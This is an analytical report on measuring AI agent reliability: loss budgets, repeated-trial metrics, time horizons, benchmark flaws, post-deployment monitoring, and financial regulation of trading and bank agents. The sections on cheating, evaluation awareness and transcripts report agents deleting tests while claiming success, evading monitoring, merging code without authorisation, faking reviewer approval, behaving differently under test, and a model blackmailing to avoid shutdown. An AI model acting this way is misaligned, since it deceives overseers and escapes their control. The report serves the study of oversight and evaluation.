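The number of trials needed is proportional to V × L, where V is the number of actions the agent can take in a day and L is the most it can lose on each. A retailer that allows 200 refunds a day of up to $50 each could lose $10,000 a day if every refund were wrong. If it accepts an expected loss of $600 a day, it needs only 50 trials without a failure.

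This gives people who favour extending autonomy gradually a way to size each step. If the retailer starts at 200 refunds a day and checks every one, it has 2,000 results after ten days. If all are correct, they support an exposure of $400,000, or 8,000 refunds a day at the same cap. That fortyfold increase is justified only if the larger volume brings the same sort of claims. This is a strong assumption, because the larger volume may attract fraudsters who would not bother with an agent that pays 200 refunds a day.

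The budget covers an average day, and some days will be much worse. If errors were independent, an agent that averaged 15 a day would make more than 25 on fewer than one day in a hundred. But errors with a common cause occur together. If a customer finds a sentence that always persuades the agent and posts it online, the loss could in principle approach the full exposure of $2 million. The retailer needs a separate hard limit for this case. Hsu and colleagues' list of controls includes velocity caps, which limit how many transactions an agent can make in a given period.

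The formula also covers only the failures the retailer has counted. Wrongful refusals cost customers money but don't appear in a budget for wrong payments. The retailer can give them their own failure rate and loss, add the two expected losses and keep the total within the budget, but it then has to put a monetary value on the time customers lose.

### Long tasks and repeated tasks

So far, each trial has covered a whole claim, from the customer's message to the agent's last reply. Testing individual steps instead would make the agent look more reliable, because errors compound over a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes 95% of five-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 95% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

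Agents can do better than this by correcting themselves. If an agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, its effective failure rate per step falls to 0.5% and it completes 61% of the 100-step tasks. Agents can also do worse, if early errors make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened to models that answered without first reasoning at length, while the accuracy of Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed relatively stable to the hundredth turn.

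An organisation can limit how much errors compound by checking an agent's work more often. Suppose it divides the 100 steps into ten blocks and checks the result of each, letting the agent redo a failed block once. A block succeeds at the first attempt about 90% of the time and within two attempts about 99% of the time, so the agent completes 91% of its tasks instead of 37%. This works only if the check catches every failure and the agent can undo the failed block, which it can't do if the block ends with an email to a customer.

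Many agents also do the same task repeatedly, and an agent that reconciles accounts correctly on Monday may fail with identical accounts on Tuesday. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, which rises with more attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimates for an agent that succeeds in c of n trials:

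pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If a refund agent settles a difficult claim correctly in six of eight trials, its pass^2 is 15/28 (54%) and its pass@2 is 27/28 (96%). For the formulas to hold, the tester must reset everything between trials, so that a refund in one doesn't change the order record in the next.

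The measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt there but only 25% of the time on all eight. Much newer models show the same pattern on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial audit work. The last column shows what pass^8 would be if every task were equally hard for the model and the runs were independent:

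| Model | Succeeds in one run | Succeeds in all eight | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using the gap between the last two columns to test for hidden correlation between runs, which arises when some tasks are consistently easy for a model and others consistently hard. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash do equally well on a single run, but Gemini solves about a fifth of the tasks every time, while Kimi solves no task every time. An organisation could give Gemini that fifth of the work if it could identify those tasks in advance.

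Published scores often don't show the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### What the evidence shows about current agents

Rabanser and colleagues carried out the broadest of these tests of repeated behaviour. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Their twelve measures cover four properties:

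| Property | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, actions and cost | Low for outcomes in all models; agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy fell after rewording, format changes and tool faults | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
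| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results | Recent models judged their average success better, but not always which tasks they would fail |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how seriously | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability, which averages the first three properties, improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

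On τ-bench, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, so they would be a poor basis for choosing which cases a person reviews. Only the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly better than chance. A scheme like CHAP, which bases the amount of review on such scores, would have let many wrong answers through without review.

Consistency has improved slowly partly because of how the researchers measure it. They score each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the maximum, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. A model that starts to solve problems it used to fail every time can get a lower consistency score as it improves. The measure is defensible because predictable failures are easier to plan around, but a loss budget depends on the failure rate,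 which has fallen.

These tests are also too small to support much autonomy. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks in every run could still fail on up to 11% of new ones at 95% confidence, assuming the tasks were a random sample of real requests and repeated runs provided no extra evidence. For the 165 GAIA tasks, the limit is 1.8%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. To establish a failure rate of 0.1%, a tester needs an answer key with an error rate far below 0.1%. The study also used only one software setup for each benchmark and had a language model judge safety.

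METR's time horizons measure how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to a given level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from METR's older set of tasks, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

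If the model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, the drop would be much smaller. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this simple assumption fitted METR's earlier data about as well as METR's own curve did. A model then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The ratio between the horizons is

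T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

For Claude Opus 4.5, this extrapolation from the 50% figure predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. Anyone who relied on that prediction would have trusted the model with tasks far too long for it.

Estimates at higher success rates are even less certain. A constant failure rate would put the model's 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR fits a different curve, in which the chance of success at length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Extending that curve through the two published figures gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Both numbers are extrapolations, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, says its dataset was too small to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%. Even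 a 95% success rate would be too low for most unsupervised work.

How the data are modelled also affects estimates of the 80% horizon. Ord quotes horizons for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's revised figures of March 2026 as about 55 and 20 minutes, so the 80% horizon rose by a third while the 50% horizon fell slightly. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

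METR (2026) has since expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. This narrows the estimates, but a model that succeeded at all 31 could still fail on up to 9% of similar tasks. Zhao also reports Merlet Echavarría's finding that, on the newer set, a model's ordinary 50% horizon is on average 2.4 times as long as the tasks it has an even chance of completing four times out of four. At that ratio, a four-hour horizon would shrink to about 1 hour 40 minutes.

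Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, which affects how long it should run unsupervised. Ord later abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that the risk declines. Zhao objects that METR's curve can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays at 10% an hour on half its tasks and 50% an hour on the rest. It fails on 30% of all tasks in the first hour, but on only 24% of those still going in the second, because half of the hard tasks have already failed, compared with a tenth of the easy ones.

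Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the risk declines within a task. For the five most capable models in the older release, the results suggested that it rises. That result depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the newer release it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. It would be unwise to leave an agent alone for longer in the belief that it has already got through the difficult part.

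### Failure rates too low to test

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes a few thousand trials, which most businesses can manage. Systems that could kill people require an impractical amount of testing. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and by the 3/n rule a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one. A thousand test rigs running continuously would take about 340 years. A car fleet that had to show fewer than one death per 100 million miles would need to drive 300 million miles without a death, and a substantial software update would cast doubt on whether the miles already driven still applied.

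Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't feasibly establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described similar limits the same year. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in 2016. Even at ordinary failure rates, past success is weaker evidence than it looks. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees 2,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 2,000 will also be clean is only about even. An agent handling 10,000 refunds a day would get through those next 2,000 in under five hours.

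One reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance. Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with what an assessor already has grounds to believe, and fills in everything else in the least favourable way. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ, before any test, that the failure rate is no higher than a very low value ε. The method puts the remaining doubt on a rate just above the target p, where clean trials are least able to rule it out. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at or below p is at least

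θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Without any prior belief, an assessor needs 2,995 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.01% needs only 830, but one who is only 50% confident of this needs about 3,270. The method therefore reduces testing only for assessors who already have good evidence.

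For conventional software, that evidence might come from formal analysis of the code or the record of similar systems. It is harder to find for a language model, since nobody can inspect one and conclude that it has no faults. A retailer could reasonably have 90% prior confidence in the code that enforces its $200 cap, but would struggle to justify the same confidence in the agent's judgement of a disputed claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that if the assessor states prior beliefs too coarsely, a single failure makes the method treat the software as almost completely unreliable. With more detailed beliefs, further trials without failures can restore some confidence.

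The approach may be most useful for updates and gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries evidence across a software change, assuming the change was an improvement. It also describes a staged method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer releases a few vehicles, calculates a conservative chance that they will run without failure for a limited period, and releases more as the record grows. A retailer could treat a model update the same way, but it would need a reason to believe that the new model is no worse at refunds, and a higher score on a coding benchmark wouldn't provide one.

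Testers can also focus on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent and the agent makes expensive mistakes only on those. If it handles 299 fraudulent claims without such a mistake, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on them is below 1%, and so that its overall rate is below 0.01%. Establishing the same overall rate with randomly chosen claims would take about 30,000 trials. Hsu and colleagues want test plans to include hostile inputs, conflicting instructions, outdated data, network failures and delayed handoffs, all of which are rare in an ordinary sample.

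The saving depends on knowing which kinds of claims the agent gets wrong and how common those claims will be. If the agent also errs on honest claims, the retailer has to test them separately, which may again take thousands of trials. The share of fraudulent claims can also rise once fraudsters learn how the agent works. Stress tests are better at finding faults than at estimating how often they will occur.

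The remaining reply is to limit the loss from each failure, so that a modest bound on the failure rate is enough. An agent that can lose at most $40 at a time doesn't need a one-in-a-million failure rate. But this works only if someone can state the maximum loss and enforce it. If a single wrong action could kill someone, a spending cap doesn't reduce L, and the organisation has to lower V instead, by taking that action away from the agent or having a person decide each time. If a person decides, the organisation also needs to test how often that person catches the agent's mistakes.

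## Whether test results hold once the agent is in use

The loss budget for the refund agent relied on 2,000 clean trials, which put its failure rate at no more than 0.15%. That bound covers only claims like those in the trials. Suppose customers start sending photographs as proof of damage, which none did during the test. These claims soon make up 2% of the total, and the agent gets half of them wrong. If q is the share of claims that the test lacked, the failure rate in use is

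p_use = (1 − q) × p_test + q × p_new = 0.98 × 0.15% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 1.15%

This is nearly eight times the bound, and the expected daily loss rises from $3,000 to about $23,000. Even a million trials of the old kind without a failure could remove only the first term, leaving a failure rate of 1%. Test results can also be misleading for the cases the tests do include.

### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to compare coding agents. Each problem describes a fault in an open-source project, and automated tests check the agent's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the set (82 problems), so even a flawless programmer could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also audited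 the harder SWE-bench Pro and found flaws in about 30% of its 731 tasks.

An audit of failed tasks mostly finds faults that make agents look worse than they are, because the faults that inflate scores are among the tasks agents passed. OpenAI found that some SWE-bench Verified problems were in models' training data, which can raise their scores without making them better at new problems. A research note linked from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's checks would not be good enough for the projects to merge.

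A retailer can make the same mistake with its own trials. If staff recheck only the refunds marked as wrong, they will change some of those marks to right but never discover a wrong refund that was marked as right. The recheck can then only lower the measured failure rate. Also rechecking a random sample of the refunds marked as right avoids this, although most of those checks will find no error.

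### Cheating

An agent can satisfy the scorer without doing the job. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of integration tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. A scorer that only checked whether the remaining tests passed would have counted this as a success.

Testers who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20, its success rate is 80% when cheating counts as success, 75% when the tester discards those runs, and 60% when cheating counts as failure. The differences can be much larger. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and any one of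 them alone would give a misleading impression of the model.

Cheating should count as failure when the results are used to decide what an agent may do alone, since a retailer gains nothing from an agent that closes a complaint without settling it. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of could reasonably choose differently, because a model that cheats when it can might do the work properly if it couldn't cheat. Discarding runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it probably cheats more often on tasks that are hard for it. Undetected cheating counts as success under all of these rules.

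Alignment benchmarks test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report good results on these benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game them.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model may infer that it is being tested if simulated customers never make typing errors, or if every order in the database has the same date. It may then behave differently. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

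OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the reverse, because they would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might treat a warning in a test as part of a puzzle and try to get around it, but respect the same warning in a live system.

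The models that did better in the tests nevertheless tended to do better in production. The test results could therefore help a retailer choose between two models, but they didn't reliably show how often each would misbehave, which the retailer would need to know to set a loss budget. The tests in this study overestimated misbehaviour, but the study covered only one kind of behaviour in one company's models, and tests of other behaviours or models could underestimate it.

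Tests can also become less informative without anyone changing them. The system cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests of whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily detect that a test environment is artificial, even if the previous generation did not. If a retailer tests its agent on the same simulated customers for three years, the agent's score could change solely because newer models detect the simulation.

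Some researchers think that tests for deceptive behaviour exaggerate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such tests in 2025 for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Such tests can show what a model will do in specific circumstances, as the researchers argue, but a scenario adjusted until the model misbehaves can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

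### When the model is good and the set-up is poor

A test of the model alone also misses the instructions, tools and safeguards around it. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, tried to measure how much these matter. The study compared three models of increasing capability in healthcare and finance. Each ran in a weak set-up, with poor instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and in a fuller one that improved all of these. Over 10,000 turns that contained traps, the agents had these defect rates:

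| Model | Weak set-up | Fuller set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (8 billion parameters) | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Middle (70 billion parameters) | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Strong (Llama 4 Maverick) | 48.98% | 0.84% |

The strong model in the weak set-up failed about 90 times as often as the middle model in the fuller one. The weak model still failed on half the turns in the fuller set-up, so a better set-up can't make up for a model that isn't capable enough. These rates don't predict failures in ordinary use, because every scenario was designed to expose faults. The three models are also older and come from a single family. The fuller set-up changed many things at once, so nobody can tell from the study which of them helped.

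Bousetouane also proposes a readiness index:

PAI = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

E is the agent's score for behaviour in tests, Q is the quality of its instructions and other context, C is the evidence that it complies with the relevant rules, and G is the organisation's control over it. Each runs from 0 to 100. Because the four are multiplied, a low score on one pulls the index down more than it would in an ordinary average. If the agent has a disqualifying fault, such as a critical safety failure, a cap keeps the index below the level needed for release.

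In this sample of twelve configurations, the index added nothing to the behaviour score as a predictor of which would pass a second set of traps. All four configurations that passed had behaviour scores of at least 96, and all eight that failed had scores of about 52 or less. The behaviour score alone therefore separated them perfectly, which corresponds to an AUC of 1, where every configuration that passed ranks above every one that failed and 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper reports an AUC of 0.98 for the index but only 0.80 for the behaviour score alone, and concludes that the other evidence adds a lot, which contradicts its own table of results.

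This undermines the idea that scores for documents and governance improve the prediction, but not the case for testing whole deployments, since the behaviour scores came from running each model inside its set-up. Both sets of traps came from the same evaluation tool, ProofAgent Harness, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai. The study therefore shows that results from the tool predict further results from the same tool, which is much easier than predicting what happens when customers use the agent.

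### Drift and retesting after a change

Test results also go out of date as the agent or its surroundings change. When the organisation knows about a change, it has to decide which old results it can keep. A sensible rule is to keep only evidence about things that the change can't affect. For the refund agent, that might mean:

| What changes | What the old results still support | What to test again |
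|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | The payment cap and access rights, if their code is the same | Complete claims of every kind, including handoffs |
| The agent gets a tool for contacting couriers | The permissions on its other tools | Claims where it should use the tool, claims where it shouldn't, and sequences that combine it with refunds |
| The cap rises from $200 to $500 | The agent's handling of small, honest claims | The new cap, larger claims and attempted fraud |
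| The returns window shrinks from 30 days to 14 | Claims that the window doesn't affect | Claims just inside and outside the new limit, and old exceptions in the agent's memory |
| The retailer starts selling in France | The payment cap | Claims in French and under French consumer law |

A model update is the most expensive of these because it can affect every judgement the agent makes. A retailer that receives one every two months may be tempted to call it minor, but agreeing the tests before the update arrives can reduce that temptation. Mirto and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. This works less well when a retailer rents its model, because the vendor decides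 what changes.

Expiry dates, like those in the Agent Reliability Profile, limit how long an organisation relies on old results, but an agent's performance can drift the day after it passes a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers monitoring AI systems after deployment in a separate publication, AI 800-4. Staff could monitor the refund agent by reviewing a random 100 of its 10,000 refunds each day. At a failure rate of 0.15%, they would find about one error a week. If the rate rose to 1.15%, as in the example with photographs, they would find about eight.

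An alarm set at five errors in a week would catch that rise in its first week about nine times out of ten, and would go off by mistake less than once in 200 weeks. But by then the agent would have made about 800 wrong payments, which could cost up to $160,000. Checking 1,000 refunds a day would probably reveal the problem within a day, but would take ten times as much staff time. The retailer should therefore include losses during the delay in its loss budget, and a deployment that can do serious harm in an afternoon needs more protection than a weekly review.

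### How far the remedies go

Trials in the organisation's own environment use its actual policy, tools and permissions, so they are much closer to real use than a vendor's tests. The model may still recognise invented customers, though. Shadow mode uses real claims, which give the model much less reason to suspect a test, but it misses the fraudsters who arrive only after the agent starts paying claims. An organisation therefore also needs trials with people who try to deceive the agent.

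Hidden scenarios stop developers from training on the answers, and replacing them regularly limits the damage from leaks. But secrecy makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems are public, whereas a hidden test with a wrong answer key could mislead people for years. Replacing scenarios also makes results harder to compare, since a fall from 94% to 91% might mean the agent got worse or the new scenarios are harder. Keeping some old scenarios in each round helps to distinguish between these explanations, but the old scenarios might leak.

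A written statement of how the test differs from use takes very little work to produce. It is most useful if it includes estimates of how common each difference is and how badly the agent might handle it, which the retailer can then put into the formula for p_use. Suppose 3% of live claims come from customers who write in Spanish and the test had none. If the agent got every one of them wrong, the failure rate would rise by about three percentage points. A retailer that can't accept that increase has to test those claims or send them to a worker. The statement can't cover differences that nobody has noticed, which may well be the important ones.

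Reading transcripts of real work can find some of those. Zhang and the team behind Docent, a transcript analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. They found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in about the same share. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem here because these were ordinary sessions rather than tests. However, the rates apply only to coding, and Transluce has an interest in showing that its tool finds problems.

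Transcripts are also limited by what the agent writes in them. In some of these sessions, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then did so anyway. An agent that left this out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its research on how far models can control what appears in their reasoning. Comparing the transcript with independent records, such as the payment log, is therefore safer than relying on the agent's account.

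In October 2026 METR proposed surveying a developer's internal record of its agents' misbehaviour, and then asking whether that record understates the risk. This uses existing evidence that no test before release can supply. Apollo Research makes a related point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

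Internal records can have large gaps. METR estimated that monitoring could cover 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the monitoring caught every incident in the traffic it covered, and agents misbehaved equally often in the rest, the true number of incidents would be up to a third higher than the recorded number. It could be much higher if agents behave worse when unmonitored or if the monitoring misses incidents.

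An outsider who sees only a developer's summary can't tell which of these is the case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed Anthropic's internal report for METR, say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from that report. They could check its reasoning, but not whether Anthropic had missed incidents.

With more access, an assessor could estimate what the record lacks by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two groups search for incidents separately, for example by collecting staff reports and by reading a sample of transcripts from the same period. If they find n₁ and n₂ incidents, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

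N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If staff reported 40 incidents and the readers found 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total would be 100. Together they would have found only 58. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but both are likely to miss incidents that left no trace, so the true number would probably be higher than 100.

### Comparing scores with what happens afterwards

People who would limit an agent's autonomy to what testing has established expect agents that do well in tests to cause fewer incidents in use. A direct check would compare test scores before release with incident rates afterwards, across many deployments. OpenAI's comparison of tests and production comes closest, but it covers only one developer's models and only how they respond to warnings. METR is studying how success on benchmarks translates into real-world impact.

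Counts of incidents can't show whether test results hold once agents are in use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian magazine Профиль, reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents since the start of 2026. The Observatory collects them from users' posts on X. In one, an Australian man's agent, without his knowledge, removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner. Such cases show that agents misbehave outside tests, but nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, or how those agents had scored before release.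 A rising count may only mean that more people use agents or post about them.

Better evidence may come from Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's models, which follows an agreement signed in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will examine whether strong tests lead the models to work covertly against OpenAI, and whether the models have attempted this during internal use. The same assessors will therefore be able to compare the models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in use. If they find no attempts in either, however, they will learn little about how well the tests predict behaviour, because there will be no variation to explain.

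A more informative study would follow perhaps 100 deployments in ordinary businesses. Before release, each organisation would record its agent's test results and the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate. Afterwards, people who didn't know the scores would judge a random sample of the agent's work, using the same definition of failure as the tests. If the tests resembled use, about five deployments at most should have true failure rates above their bounds. Thirty would mean the bounds were far too optimistic, and organisations would have good reason to rely more on hard limits and less on test scores. If the bounds were too low but the best-scoring agents still caused the fewest incidents, organisations could keep using tests to choose between agents and set their loss budgets from experience in use.

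The comparison would be hard to interpret because organisations don't release agents at random. They reject those that score badly and supervise doubtful ones more closely. If a worker checks every refund a weak agent proposes, that agent may cause fewer losses than a strong one that works alone, which would make even accurate tests look useless. Researchers would need to count the mistakes that workers caught as well as those that reached customers. They would also need to run some rejected agents on live claims, without letting them pay refunds, so that the study included agents with low scores.

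## Finance: trading, payments and bank agents

Stock markets let software act without a person's approval long before language models could use tools. A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and can send thousands of orders before a trader has read the first one. Rather than wait for proof that such software was reliable, regulators required firms to test it, limit it and be able to stop it. Their rules are the closest precedent for agents that move money.

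### Rules for trading algorithms

In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out what an investment firm must do before and after it releases a trading algorithm. The right-hand column applies each step to a payment agent:

| Step | What the regulation requires | Equivalent for a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Trials in an environment separate from live trading, and sign-off by a designated person | Trials with copies of real payments and no live credentials |
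| Release | Preset limits on the instruments, the orders, the positions and the number of trading venues | A few payees, small amounts and a low daily total |
| Check each order | Limits on price, value and volume, and a throttle on repeated executions | A cap on each payment and on repeated payments to the same account |
| Watch and stop | Real-time alerts within five seconds, and a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders | Alerts to someone who can revoke the agent's credentials and recall queued payments |
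| Validate | A yearly self-assessment and validation report, with stress tests at twice the recent peak volume | New trials each year, and after material changes |

The regulation combines testing before release, checks on each action and gradual extension, which supporters of agents often treat as alternatives. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials. A firm can comply without estimating how often its algorithm errs, so the limits have to protect the market from whatever the tests miss.

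The United States relied mainly on limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have systems that block certain orders. These include orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

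Knight Capital, a large American broker, broke this rule in August 2012. It installed new code for routing customers' orders on all but one of its servers. That server still held an obsolete function, which the new orders switched on. The function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once the large order was filled. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. The losses nearly destroyed the firm, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

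According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had no control just before orders reached the market to compare those leaving its router with those that had entered it. Such a comparison would have caught the fault even if nobody had foreseen its cause. Knight did have a position limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but the limit wasn't connected to software that could block orders. A bank makes the same mistake if its policy caps an agent's payments but the agent's live credentials don't enforce the cap.

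Knight's attempt to stop the losses made them worse. Its staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working, and those servers then malfunctioned too. A firm that relies on being able to stop an agent therefore has to rehearse stopping it, including in cases where nobody yet knows what is wrong.

The trading rules only partly suit bank agents. Software can check an order against a limit because an order consists largely of numbers, but whether to make a payment may depend on whether an invoice is genuine. Yearly validation is also too infrequent for an agent whose vendor updates the model every two months. A kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it offers little protection once a bank's agent has sent the money.

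### The gap in American bank guidance

Banks also have long experience of checking statistical models, such as those that score borrowers or forecast losses. From 2011 American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance describes validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and continuing to monitor it. It also describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

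The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves banks to choose controls for them through their general risk management. As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a process. For example, if a bank uses a conventional statistical model to score transactions for signs of money laundering and an agent to investigate those with high scores, the guidance covers only the model.

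The exclusion leaves agents without a recognised method of validation, but banks would have no legal duty to use that method even if SR 26-2 covered agents. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

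Regulators have presented the exclusion as giving banks room to adopt generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting on 1 May that she expected other risk-management practices to support its use, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. There is also a technical argument for the exclusion. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which a bank can compare with results. Much of what an agent produces when it reads a customer's file, writes an explanation and closes a case doesn't fit this definition.

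Critics answer that the risks exist whether or not the guidance mentions them. In American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves, and *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must face these risks anyway. Mike Hsu, who used to run one of the three agencies as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and his colleagues say that supervisors have not set out what they expect. They warn that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before a shared framework exists, regulators will probably respond with crude rules that also hold back useful agents.

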